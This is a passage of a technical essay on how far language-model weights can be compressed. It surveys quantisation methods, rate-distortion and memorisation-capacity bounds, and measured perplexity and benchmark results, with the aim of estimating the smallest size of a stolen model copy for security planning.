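The columns of real models receive very different numbers of bits. Lifar and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, to 2 bits per weight and examined two of its middle layers. In each matrix, the column with the most bits used between 3.4 and 4.5 bits per weight.

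GPTQ's worst case may be rare in practice. In *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) used the covariance matrices of the layer inputs in Llama-3-8B to calculate how many bits WaterSIC would save over GPTQ in each layer at high rates. After a random rotation of the inputs, which makes the ℓₖ² more equal, the saving shrank to about 0.1 bits per weight, depending on the type of layer. They skipped layers whose inputs did not vary in some direction, because |Σ| is then zero and the high-rate formula does not apply. By this calculation, GPTQ with rotation is roughly 0.35 bits above the limit. Engineers had been using both GPTQ and rotations since 2023, so they came this close to the limit before anyone had calculated it.

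### Perplexity at 1 to 4 bits per weight

Lifar and colleagues then tested WaterSIC on real weights. The full algorithm adds several corrections to the scheme above, including one that adjusts each layer for the errors that earlier compressed layers introduced into its inputs. A tuned version trains the row and column scale factors to bring the compressed model's predictions as close as possible to the original's, using about 2.4 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The integers stay fixed, so tuning doesn't make the file larger.

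These are the perplexities of Llama-3.2-1B on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The original model is in a 16-bit format, and the last column shows GPTQ with entropy coding at the nearest tested rate, which is always within 0.06 bits.

| Bits per weight | Ratio to 16-bit original | WaterSIC | WaterSIC, tuned | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 9.76 | – | – |
| 4 | 4 | 9.92 | 9.91 | 10.66 |
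| 3 | 5.3 | 10.57 | 10.45 | 13.99 |
| 2.5 | 6.4 | 11.83 | 11.33 | 17.74 |
| 2 | 8 | 16.19 | 13.59 | 86.80 |
| 1.5 | 10.7 | 30.73 | 18.50 | over 1,000 |
| 1 | 16 | 82.44 | 30.47 | – |

(Another table in the same paper has slightly different values, 9.73 for the original and 32.85 for the tuned model at 1 bit.)

Without tuning, compression raises the log loss by about 0.016 nats at 4 bits, 0.08 at 3, 0.51 at 2 and 2.13 at 1. Removing a bit multiplies the increase by between four and a little over six. Rate-distortion theory predicts a factor of four for small errors, because the loss should then rise roughly in proportion to the squared error. The agreement is fairly good for a formula that uses only the variances of the model's weights and inputs.

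Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about eight billion weights, tolerates compression better. Lifar and colleagues took the GPTQ figures for this model from earlier work. The table also includes MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Bits per weight | Ratio to 16-bit original | WaterSIC | WaterSIC, tuned | GPTQ | MMLU, untuned WaterSIC |
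|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 9.73 | – | – | 73.0% |
| 4.125 | 3.9 | 9.79 | 9.67 | 9.81 | 72.8% |
| 3.125 | 5.1 | 10.03 | 9.73 | 10.34 | 70.5% |
| 2.625 | 6.1 | 10.44 | 9.85 | – | – |
| 2.125 | 7.5 | 11.37 | 10.18 | 13.97 | 61.1% |
| 1.62 | 9.9 | 14.45 | 11.27 | – | – |
| 1.12 | 14.3 | 25.59 | 14.54 | – | – |

At 4.125 bits, the tuned model has a lower perplexity than the original because the tuning text comes from the same collection as the test text. On C4, a collection of web pages, its perplexity is slightly higher than the original's, at 13.49 against 13.30.

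The perplexity of Llama-3-70B, the largest model tested, rose from 2.86 to 3.04 at 4 bits and to 6.96 at 2 bits, or 5.68 with tuning.

At low rates, tests on Wikipedia text make the compressed models look better than they are, because the calibration data also came from Wikipedia. On C4, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 12.77 to 15.26 at 3 bits, 37.73 at 2 bits and 643 at 1 bit. Tuning on Wikipedia text lowered the 1-bit perplexity to 161.

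The rates in the tables are entropies, averaged over the layers. Actual files are slightly larger. When Lifar and colleagues ran the standard compressor Zstandard on matrices quantised to a target of 2 bits per weight, the compressed matrices took between 2.00 and 2.14 bits per weight.

The output layer, which turns the model's final calculation into a score for every possible token, can make a bigger difference. *SoftWater* (Cavalcanti and Wilson, 2026) points out that quantisation methods usually leave this layer at 16 bits and omit it from the reported rate. The layer holds 21% of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B, so a nominal "2-bit" version with a 16-bit output layer averages nearly 5 bits per weight. The share falls as models grow, from 30% in Google's open model Gemma-3-1B to 16% in the larger Gemma-3-4B. The output layer should therefore matter little for the very large models that companies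 most want to protect.

### The case that no large gain remains

If WaterSIC really is only 0.255 bits per weight from the limit, then even a perfect quantiser, with unlimited computing power and a codebook of any size, could save no more than that. For a model with a trillion weights, the saving would be 32 GB. A copy at 3 bits per weight would shrink from 375 GB to 343 GB, and its compression ratio relative to a 16-bit original would rise from 5.3 to 5.8. A defender could measure how badly the best current quantiser damages the model at each size, allow for a further saving of 0.255 bits per weight, and rely on the result permanently.

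The converse is the only evidence about compression that applies to every encoder, since experiments show only what today's methods achieve. Lifar and colleagues argue that reliably estimating how many bits per weight a model needs requires some confidence that the quantisation algorithm is nearly optimal, and that WaterSIC provides that confidence.

But Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, two of the four people behind WaterSIC, conclude that practical methods still have room for improvement. Some of their reasons concern the speed of running a model. For example, entropy decoding on a GPU is about ten times slower than loading uncompressed weights. That hardly matters to a thief, who needs to decompress the file only once. Their main reason, which does matter to a thief, is that the analysis applies to high rates, while at about 0.5 to 2 bits per weight other effects become important, including any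 structure in the weight matrices.

### What the theorem covers

The 0.255-bit theorem applies to one layer whose weights are independent Gaussian numbers, in the limit where the permitted error goes to zero and the number of rows goes to infinity. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy checked it numerically with random Gaussian weights and the input covariance of one layer of Llama-3-8B, and the gap was close to a quarter of a bit at high rates. Real weights fit the Gaussian model only roughly, so Babaoglu and colleagues first rotate them in blocks to bring them closer to it.

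High-rate calculations can be badly off at low rates. By those calculations, GPTQ with rotation is about 0.1 bits per weight behind WaterSIC, but in the tests on Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ needed more than 2.5 bits per weight to match WaterSIC at 2. Some of that difference may come from the test setup, because the GPTQ settings that Lifar and colleagues list include no rotation and the full WaterSIC algorithm has extra corrections. But nobody has proved that WaterSIC stays within a quarter of a bit of the limit at 1 or 2 bits per weight. A gap of that size would also matter more at those rates, since it is 6% of a 4-bit file and 25% of a 1-bit file.

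The restriction to one layer at a time is just as serious, because a thief cares about the whole model. Tuning reduced the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B at 1 bit from 82 to 30 without making the file larger, although each layer had supposedly been quantised almost as well as possible. The choice of text matters too. At 2 bits, calibrating on a broad mixture of web text and other sources instead of Wikipedia, and tuning on the same mixture, lowered the C4 perplexity from 27.8 to 17.4. PV-Tuning, a 2024 method that keeps training the quantised weights, beat WaterSIC on Llama-3-8B at about 2 bits, with a C4 perplexity of 8.29 against 9.60 for WaterSIC's best tuned version and 7.10 for the original model. These gains don't contradict the theorem, because they come from choosing errors that do less harm to the model as a whole.

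Cavalcanti and Wilson found a similar gain in the output layer. They accept that WaterSIC is nearly optimal for layer error, but in this layer they instead minimise the KL divergence between the original and compressed predictions. Their method uses fine grids for common tokens and coarse ones for rare tokens. Across five models with 1 to 32 billion weights, it beat WaterSIC at the same rate on 59 of 60 test points. At 2 bits, it cut the KL divergence caused by compressing this layer by a factor of 6.5 to 8.3. If an extra bit reduces the divergence to a quarter, this cut is equivalent to saving about 1.4 to 1.5 bits per weight in this layer, more than five times the quarter of a bit that supposedly remained to be gained.

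Weights could be compressed further by dividing bits differently among layers. WaterSIC gives every matrix roughly the same rate, but the argument for giving columns different rates also applies to matrices when errors in some do more harm than errors in others.

Far below 1 bit per weight, the water-filling bound still holds for Gaussian weights, but it may rule out very little compression. Suppose that one direction in a hundred carries 99% of the variance of a layer's inputs, and the other 99 share the rest equally. The best code then uses 6.6 bits per row for the strong direction and none for the others, which averages 0.066 bits per weight. The squared error is about 1% of the output's variance. If all hundred directions were equally strong, the same number of bits would leave an error of 91%. The smallest copy the theory permits therefore depends on each layer's inputs and on how much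 error the model can tolerate, and the theorem does not specify the tolerable error.

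## The view that stored knowledge sets the limit

A model's minimum file size can also be estimated from how much it knows, without any theory of its weights. In most experiments on small models, training could store at most 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. On this view, a 16-bit model filled to capacity with facts can shrink by a factor of four to eight before it has to lose any.

### The counting argument

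Suppose 1,000 people each have a random four-digit number and a model can output all of them. There are 10,000^1,000 possible lists of numbers, so the list carries 1,000 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13,288 bits. A file of k bits can take only 2^k different values, and each value leads to one set of answers. If k is less than 13,288, there are lists that no file of that size can produce. More generally, if a file lets its holder answer questions whose answers carry K bits the holder could not otherwise predict, the file must have at least K bits, on average over the possible answers.

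Real models make mistakes, and Fano's inequality extends the argument to them. Let each fact have M equally likely values, and let ε be the share of facts that the model gets wrong. Someone who knows the right answers could repair the model's list. Marking the wrong answers takes about h(ε) bits per fact, where h is the entropy of a biased coin as before, and giving the right value for each wrong answer takes another log₂(M − 1) bits. The file and the repairs together reproduce the full list, so they need at least log₂ M bits per fact between them. That leaves for the file at least

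log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1) bits per fact

For the 1,000 four-digit numbers, the minimum is:

| Share of numbers the model gets right | Minimum file size in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13,288 |
| 90% | 11,490 |
| 50% | 5,644 |
| 10% | 860 |

When M = 2, the expression becomes 1 − h(ε), the rate for coin flips. This is rate-distortion theory again, but the source is the list of answers instead of the weights.

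A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and repairing an answer with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The file must therefore hold at least the information in the answers minus the total bits needed to repair them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, proved a fuller version of this bound for facts about named people. Their version also counts the bits needed to learn the names and the lists of possible values.

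The argument assumes nothing about the distribution of the weights, and it covers the whole model instead of a single layer. Retraining cannot restore a lost answer unless the new training text contains it. The argument does require the answers to be random to the receiver. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that one fixed set of facts has no minimum size, because a programmer could write the facts into the software that runs the model. Facts that a thief can relearn from public text don't count towards K.

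The minimum applies to the number of bits in the file, regardless of the number of weights. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, can memorise labels for N sufficiently distinct inputs with only about √N weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million yes-or-no labels would need roughly a thousand weights. But the labels carry a million bits, so each weight would have to hold about a thousand bits. Deleting weights therefore doesn't make the file smaller if the remaining weights need correspondingly more bits.

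### Measuring capacity with invented people

To measure how much knowledge training can store in a model, Allen-Zhu and Li invented people. Each person had a name drawn from 160 million possibilities and a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Together, these attributes carry 47.6 bits, not counting the name. A program turned the facts into short English biographies with varied wording. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models, with 1 million to 500 million weights, on every fact 1,000 times. They then added up each model's prediction loss on the names and attributes only.

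The best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 100 million weights can hold the details of about 3.8 million such people. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half.

The figure hardly depended on the network's design. It stayed close to 2 bits per weight even when Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think models store facts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which used just 8.8% of its weights for each token, capacity per weight was only 1.3 times lower. Capacity therefore depends much more on the total number of weights than on the number in use.

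Training made a much larger difference. Models stored about 1 bit per weight, instead of 2, when each fact appeared only 100 times in training. When seven-eighths of the training text described a huge number of other people, each mentioned rarely, the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of 20, again with 100 exposures to each useful fact.

Allen-Zhu and Li also compressed the finished models with GPTQ. At 8 bits per weight the models lost almost no facts, but at 4 bits their capacity dropped to 0.7 bits per weight. A 4-bit file has twice as much room as the facts need, so the counting argument doesn't explain this loss. GPTQ wasted much of that room. WaterSIC might keep more facts, but Lifar and colleagues did not measure that.

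In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested whether models keep more if they are trained at low precision from the start. They used the same kind of biographies, on models of 2.5 to 50 million weights. At 4 bits, the smallest model stored 89% as much as its 16-bit counterpart, and the largest stored 32%. With ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, the smallest stored 36% as much and the largest 6%.

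Much of the ternary loss came from unstable training. The larger models learned the facts but lost most of them when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, stayed too long in a certain range. A different learning-rate schedule raised the capacity of the largest ternary model 4.3-fold, to about a quarter of the 16-bit figure. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also tried compressing models after training, but none of their methods left any measurable capacity below 4 bits.

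Perplexity was a poor indicator of these losses. In ternary models with up to 25 million weights, perplexity was 1.4 to 1.6 times as high as in the 16-bit versions, while capacity was 2.7 to 11 times lower. The WaterSIC results at 2 and 3 bits are mostly perplexities, so a considerable loss of facts may have gone undetected. However, the capacity experiments filled the models with at least as many facts as they could hold, and a model with spare capacity may lose fewer.

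### Measuring capacity with random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. A model that has never seen a string can't predict it better than chance, so a model that needs fewer than 704 bits to encode a string must have stored the difference during training. As the number of strings grew, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took the highest value as the model's capacity.

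They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. They measured capacity only on models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights. They used larger models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, to test whether an outsider could tell if a given text had been in the training data. Averaged over model shapes, capacity was 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

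Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the experiment by further training a small model pretrained on Wikipedia text. When all 2.2 million weights could change, the model stored 3.95 bits per weight. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged, stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per added weight.

Song and Ye (2026) report a much lower figure in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They trained tiny transformers, with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 weights, to give a random label for each sequence of four random tokens. Capacity grew by 0.785 bits for each additional weight.

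If a model had stored as much as these experiments found possible, and every bit of it had to survive, the largest possible compression ratios would be:

| Measurement | What the model stored | Bits per weight | Maximum ratio to a 16-bit original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | Random strings | 3.95 | 4.1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Biographies | 2 | 8 |
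| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Biographies | 1 | 16 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 | 20 |

The ratios are half as large for an 8-bit original. At the lowest figure, 0.785 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model would take 98 GB.

The estimates differ partly because some models trained for longer. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the full model had stored 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slowly. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps.

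Capacity estimates also depend on the data. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, so their total leaves out any capacity used for English wording. When the data are random strings, every token counts toward the total.

Song and Ye used settings that discourage memorisation. Dropout randomly switched off parts of the network during training, and strong weight decay pulled the weights towards zero. Their models also learned from only one label per sequence, while a model that memorises a string learns from all 64 tokens.

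The number of bits stored per weight can also depend on which weights are available for storage. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of nearly equal size and found that those in the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per weight, while those in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stored 2.03.

Each of these numbers is a lower bound on what a weight can hold. Morris and colleagues note that training may not find the best possible solution, so they can only measure a lower bound on capacity, and Song and Ye describe their own figure as storage achieved. For the models in these experiments, the amount stored sets a firm minimum file size. If one of them has stored 3.6 bits per weight, nobody can compress it to 3 without losing some of the strings. For any other model, the figures only suggest how much it might contain.

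### Facts and skills in real models

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same relationship in models that companies have released. He wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, with help from a language model and public databases. Examples include when a little-known museum opened and what field a computer scientist works in. He removed the ambiguous questions and put the remaining 1,311 to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights.

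Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by about 16 percentage points. The logarithm of the number of weights explained 91% of the variation between models. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted recall better (R² = 0.67) than the number used for each token (R² = 0.41). This agrees with the experiments on invented people.

Li then asked whether newer models store facts in fewer weights. Under a proposed "densing law" for reasoning and general ability, the number of weights needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. If this also held for facts, recall at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Scores at a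 fixed size on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month.

To explain the difference, Li divides a model's weights into three parts, which hold facts, knowledge of language, and procedures such as reasoning and following instructions. Better training can teach a procedure with fewer weights because one rule covers many cases. But no rule gives the year a particular bridge opened. If it could plausibly have opened in any of around 500 years, storing the year takes about 9 bits, and better training can't reduce that.

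The division is useful, but Li assumed it and did not measure how many weights do each job. The same weight may well do several. Many skills also depend on facts. A programmer has to know the names of functions, and a chemist has to know the properties of compounds.

In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) checked the first version of the paper, which used Li's method to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. They judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the code set negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and changed the scoring. His revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

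That range reflects an error of about a factor of 3.2 in either direction, and the uncertainty is probably larger above a trillion weights, where there are few open models to compare against. Models that decline to answer also look smaller than they are. The method estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion weights and the older Opus 4.5 at 892 billion, and Li attributes the lower figure for Opus 4.8 to more frequent refusals.

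The finding that recall at a fixed size did not improve over time is more robust. It held when Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with corrections for vendor and model family, and with both ways of scoring. SimpleQA, a separate test of factual knowledge, also showed almost no trend, although only ten models had published scores.

The strong correlation with size deserves more caution, because Li chose the questions in a way that favoured it. He sorted them by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped about 15% because a weaker model had succeeded where a stronger one failed. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its score from the others, the R² was still 0.907, but that test used the same questions.

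Even if both findings are right, they concern the number of weights rather than the number of bits. Li did not compress the models or estimate how many bits of facts they contain. The amount of knowledge per weight could be constant whether the weights are full or mostly empty.

### How much of the capacity a thief needs

Nobody knows how full a large commercial model is. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That much would fill a model with 7 billion weights. In a model with a trillion weights, it would take up 1.75 GB in total, or 0.014 bits per weight. The estimate is rough, and large models are also trained on much other text and code. Li cites a much higher estimate, by Lu and colleagues, that memorising all the facts in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights.

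Experiments on ordinary text suggest that models don't keep accumulating details from their training data. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on web pages, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Given more text, they memorised less of it and relied more on general patterns. Companies train large models on far more text than the models could memorise. Some facts recur often enough for a model to memorise them, but most details don't, and the training experiments with 100 exposures suggest that models may store even fairly common facts at only half the achievable density.

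The minimum also shrinks if the thief doesn't need everything. A copy that keeps a tenth of the facts needs only about a tenth of the bits for facts, provided that the compressor can find and remove the rest. Ordinary quantisation can't target facts this precisely, and it seems to damage rare knowledge first. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantised small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. Such a copy might be good enough for many purposes. Several compressed models score well on general tests at far below 2 bits per weight, but this contradicts the counting argument only if they retain all the knowledge stored in the originals.

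The counting argument sets almost no minimum size for skills. It counts only answers that the receiver can't predict, and a short rule can determine any number of answers. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo 113, a form of clock arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 113. A one-line program solves all 12,656 problems. By contrast, random labels for the half used in training would carry about 43,000 bits, enough to fill about 55,000 weights at the rate Song and Ye had measured.

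Yet the smallest networks that could divide almost without error, even on unseen problems, were only slightly smaller than that. The networks had learned the rule, but their weights did not store it compactly. A trained network may therefore need far more bits for a skill than the shortest program would, and the only way to find out how many of those bits a compressor can remove is to compress real models and test them.

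## The view that measured results are the better guide

Both theoretical views depend on something nobody can observe. Rate-distortion theory requires the probability distribution of the weights, and the counting argument requires the number of bits of facts in a commercial model.

An engineer can compress a real model and test it, which gives a file of known size and a set of scores. Experiments also cover methods that no useful theorem describes, such as deleting half of a model's sub-networks. On this view, a defender should find the smallest file that anyone has turned back into a working model and base plans on its size.

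### Around 4 bits

Quantising to 4 bits has been routine since about 2023 and reduces quality only slightly. *Float8@2bits* (2026) compares several formats on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. The 16-bit original has a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText-2. This rises to 5.65 in NF4 and 5.68 in HQQ, two popular 4-bit formats, while the average score on eight other tests stays at 64.9%. EntQuant, the paper's own method, entropy-codes 8-bit floating-point values, so the average number of bits per weight need not be whole. At 3.5 bits, it has a perplexity of 5.73 and an average score of 64.7%.

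The files are larger than they would be if every weight were stored at these rates. The NF4 version takes 3.9 GiB, compared with 12.6 GiB for the original, and averages almost 5 bits per weight over the whole model. The 3.5-bit version averages about 4.3 bits. Scale factors and layers left at higher precision probably account for most of the difference.

Some developers already release models in a 4-bit format, so a thief would gain nothing by compressing them to 4 bits. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion weights.

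### Between 2 and 3 bits

At 2 bits per weight, a quantiser that rounds each weight separately can use only four values. For a Gaussian source, the best four values leave an error of about 11.8% of the variance, while the theoretical minimum is 6.25%. Coding several weights together can recover part of the difference.

AQLM, the vector method on which Babaoglu and colleagues build, splits each row of a matrix into groups of eight weights. It approximates each group by a sum of vectors, one from each of several learned codebooks. With two codebooks of 256 vectors, each group needs two 8-bit indices, or 2 bits per weight. If codebook entries have 16 bits each, storing both codebooks adds 0.004 bits per weight for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. A single codebook of 65,536 vectors would also need 2 bits per weight for indices and could be more accurate, but storing it would add half a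 bit per weight.

Trellis codes get the benefit of longer blocks without a large codebook. The decoder moves a window of, say, 16 bits along the file, advancing two bits for each weight. A fixed rule turns the window's contents into the weight's value. Each weight therefore takes two bits to store but can have up to 65,536 values. The encoder can't choose these values freely, because neighbouring weights share most of their bits, so it searches for the string of bits whose whole sequence of values best fits the original weights.

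Quantisation-aware training adapts the model to the rounding instead. The training program keeps a high-precision copy of the weights but uses the rounded values to make predictions. It then adjusts the high-precision copy as if no rounding had happened, and discards that copy when training ends. *ThinkBit* (2026) applies this to Qwen3 models at no more than 2.6 bits per weight, counted over the whole file. The compressed Qwen3-14B solved 90.5% of MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and scored 70.2% on MMLU.

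Quality usually falls quickly in this range. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) measures the decline in Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The rates are averages over the experts.

| Bits per expert weight | File size | Ratio to 16-bit original | MMLU |
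|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.8 GB | 1 | 67.9% |
| 3 | 19.3 GB | 5.0 | 64.8% |
| 2.5 | 16.1 GB | 6.0 | 58.2% |
| 2 | 13.1 GB | 7.4 | 50.3% |
| 1.75 | 11.7 GB | 8.3 | 44.8% |

The versions below 3 bits give some experts more bits than others. With 2 bits for every expert, the score was only 42.8%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a smaller model of the same type, did worse. In *GEMQ* (2026), its MMLU score fell from 54.9% to 47.4% at 2.5 bits and to 28.6% at 2 bits, not far above guessing.

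### A trillion-weight model at half its released size

Most compression experiments use models with fewer than 100 billion weights, but several groups have compressed Kimi-K2.5. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares three ways of roughly halving the size of that model's 4-bit experts. The comparison uses the average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic.

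| Version of Kimi-K2.5 | Average | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, 4-bit experts | 82.4% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Half the experts removed, the rest at 4 bits | 80.8% | 87.7% | 93.7% |
| Half the weights in each expert removed, the rest at 4 bits | 79.2% | 85.3% | 88.7% |
| All experts kept, at 2 bits | 77.7% | 84.4% | 92.0% |

The third version also rounds the intermediate results of the calculation to 4 bits, which makes the model faster but doesn't shrink the file, so it is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. Each version is about half the size of the released model and about an eighth the size of a 16-bit version. A copy would take up somewhat more than 250 GB.

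Removing experts worked best, which agrees with an earlier finding in *REAP the Experts* (2025), the paper behind that method. It reports that quantisation alone gives the best accuracy for a given size down to 4 bits per weight. For smaller sizes, deleting experts and keeping the remaining weights at 4 bits works better than rounding to fewer bits. Recording which experts remain takes a negligible one bit per expert.

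The 2-bit version comes from *GSQ* (2026), which tested it on harder tasks and found that it kept most of its reasoning and coding ability. On a long-context test, it scored slightly above the original up to 32,000 tokens and modestly below it at longer lengths.

A model that keeps 98% of its average score after losing half its experts evidently has many more parameters than these tests require. None of the six tests measures recall of the obscure facts that the counting argument is about, so the deleted experts may have stored many of them.

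### What "1-bit" files contain

In 2024 and 2025 several groups published post-training methods that they described as 1-bit. The name is accurate for the signs of the weights, but to rebuild the matrix, the decoder also needs scale factors, averages and a record of which weights belong to which group. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted the signs and all of this additional data in *All for 1-Bit*.

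BiLLM, for example, stores one sign bit for nearly every weight and one more bit to say which of two groups the weight is in. For each row it also stores seven 16-bit coefficients per block of columns. With blocks of 128 columns, that adds 112/128 = 0.875 bits per weight, for a total of about 2.88. The same calculation gives:

| Method | Signs | Groups and positions | Coefficients | Total bits per weight |
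|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARB-LLM | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.51 |
| BiLLM | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 2.88 |
| HBLLM | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| STBLLM | 0.5 | 1.875 | 1.125 | 3.50 |

(Small terms, such as the extra bits for the most important columns, account for the differences in the last digit.)

STBLLM removes four of every eight weights before storing the signs. This saves half a bit per weight, but recording which four remain takes seven bits, or 0.875 bits per weight. The method also sorts the remaining weights into three groups and gives each remaining weight a two-bit group label, which adds another bit per original weight.

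*HBLLM* (Chen, Ye and Jiang, 2025) reports 1.06 bits per weight for BiLLM, ARB-LLM and its own method on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Zhao and colleagues promote a rival method, so they have a motive to find overhead, but *HBLLM* supports them when it states that letting two groups share one average saves 0.25 bits per weight. That saving is about four times the 0.06 bits of overhead implied by a total of 1.06, so the total can't include these coefficients.

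*SDQ-LLM* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses more storage than the label suggests, for a different reason. Its method stretches each row of weights to, say, 2.5 times its length, then stores one sign for each element of the longer row, which takes 2.5 bits per original weight.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, AF1, stores 1.00 bits per weight, but only in the layers it compresses. Their 1-bit version of Qwen3-14B takes 2.92 GB, against 29.51 GB at 16 bits, or about 1.6 bits per weight over the whole model. The compression ratio is therefore 10, rather than the 16 that storing every weight in 1 bit would give.

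Even so, AF1 is an advance. Its 1-bit version of LLaMA-2-7B took 5.9 GPU-hours to make and has a perplexity of 11.20, while ARB-LLM's has 16.44 despite using more than twice as many bits. Quantisation-aware training gives slightly better models near 1 bit but took 40 to 228 times as long.

Compression tends to damage larger models less. At 1 bit, AF1 raised the log loss of Qwen3 by 0.59 nats with 8 billion weights, 0.43 with 14 billion and 0.39 with 32 billion. The damage is still serious. The instruction-tuned 14-billion-weight model's score fell from 94.8% to 64.7% on GSM8K, and from 69.1% to 38.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

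Models trained at about 1 bit per weight from the start do better. *pQuant* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which one such model, BitNet, kept 90% of the accuracy of a 16-bit model on general tests, compared with 79% for quantisation-aware fine-tuning of a finished model and 61% to 69% for post-training methods. pQuant's own method uses 1 bit for about 95% of the weights and 8 bits for the rest, an average of roughly 1.3. A file of this size can therefore hold a better model than current compressors produce, but these results don't show that anyone can convert an existing 16-bit model into one.

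### Two sign matrices for less than 1 bit

A file that stores a separate sign for every weight can't go below 1 bit per weight without entropy coding. NanoQuant, a 2026 method, gets below 1 bit by storing two smaller sign matrices whose product approximates the original. AF1 uses the same idea.

Let W have m rows and n columns. The compressed version is

Ŵ = Diag(s₁) U Vᵀ Diag(s₂)

where U has m rows and r columns, V has n rows and r columns, and every entry of both is +1 or −1. The vectors s₁ and s₂ hold one 16-bit scale factor for each row and column of W. To rebuild the weight in row i and column j, the decoder compares row i of U with row j of V, subtracts the number of places where they differ from the number where they agree, and multiplies the result by two scale factors. The cost is

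(r + 16)(m + n) / (mn) bits per weight

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 1,000, this comes to 0.496 bits per weight. Before scaling, each weight can take any of 1,001 values, rather than the two that a single sign allows. But the encoder has only 8.2 million signs to set 16.8 million weights, so it can't choose the weights independently.

*SHAMAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved on NanoQuant by accounting for correlations among each layer's inputs and among its outputs when fitting the two matrices. It also gave more bits to sensitive layers without changing the total. These are its WikiText-2 perplexities for the Qwen3-Base models. The uncompressed scores for two of the models come from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose test settings may differ slightly.

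| Weights in the model | 16 bits | About 1 bit | About 0.8 bits | About 0.55 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | – | 22.96 | 27.51 | 38.80 |
| 1.7 billion | – | 16.72 | 18.84 | 25.63 |
| 4 billion | 7.82 | 13.80 | 17.27 | 24.24 |
| 8 billion | 6.93 | 11.82 | 14.77 | 18.21 |
| 14 billion | – | 10.91 | – | – |

The exact rates in the 1-bit column are 0.973 for the smallest model and 0.986 for the next two. These rates cover only the matrices inside the network's layers. The calibration text comes from the same collection as the test text, which makes the results look better. For the 4-billion-weight model, the log loss rises by about 0.57 nats at 1 bit.

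Mei and colleagues report that compressing weights to 1 bit each produces an error of roughly 40% to 50% of the weights' size. This is at or slightly below 50%, the minimum that rate-distortion theory gives for independent Gaussian weights. The error can fall below that minimum because the typical size of real weights differs between rows and columns, and the scale factors account for this.

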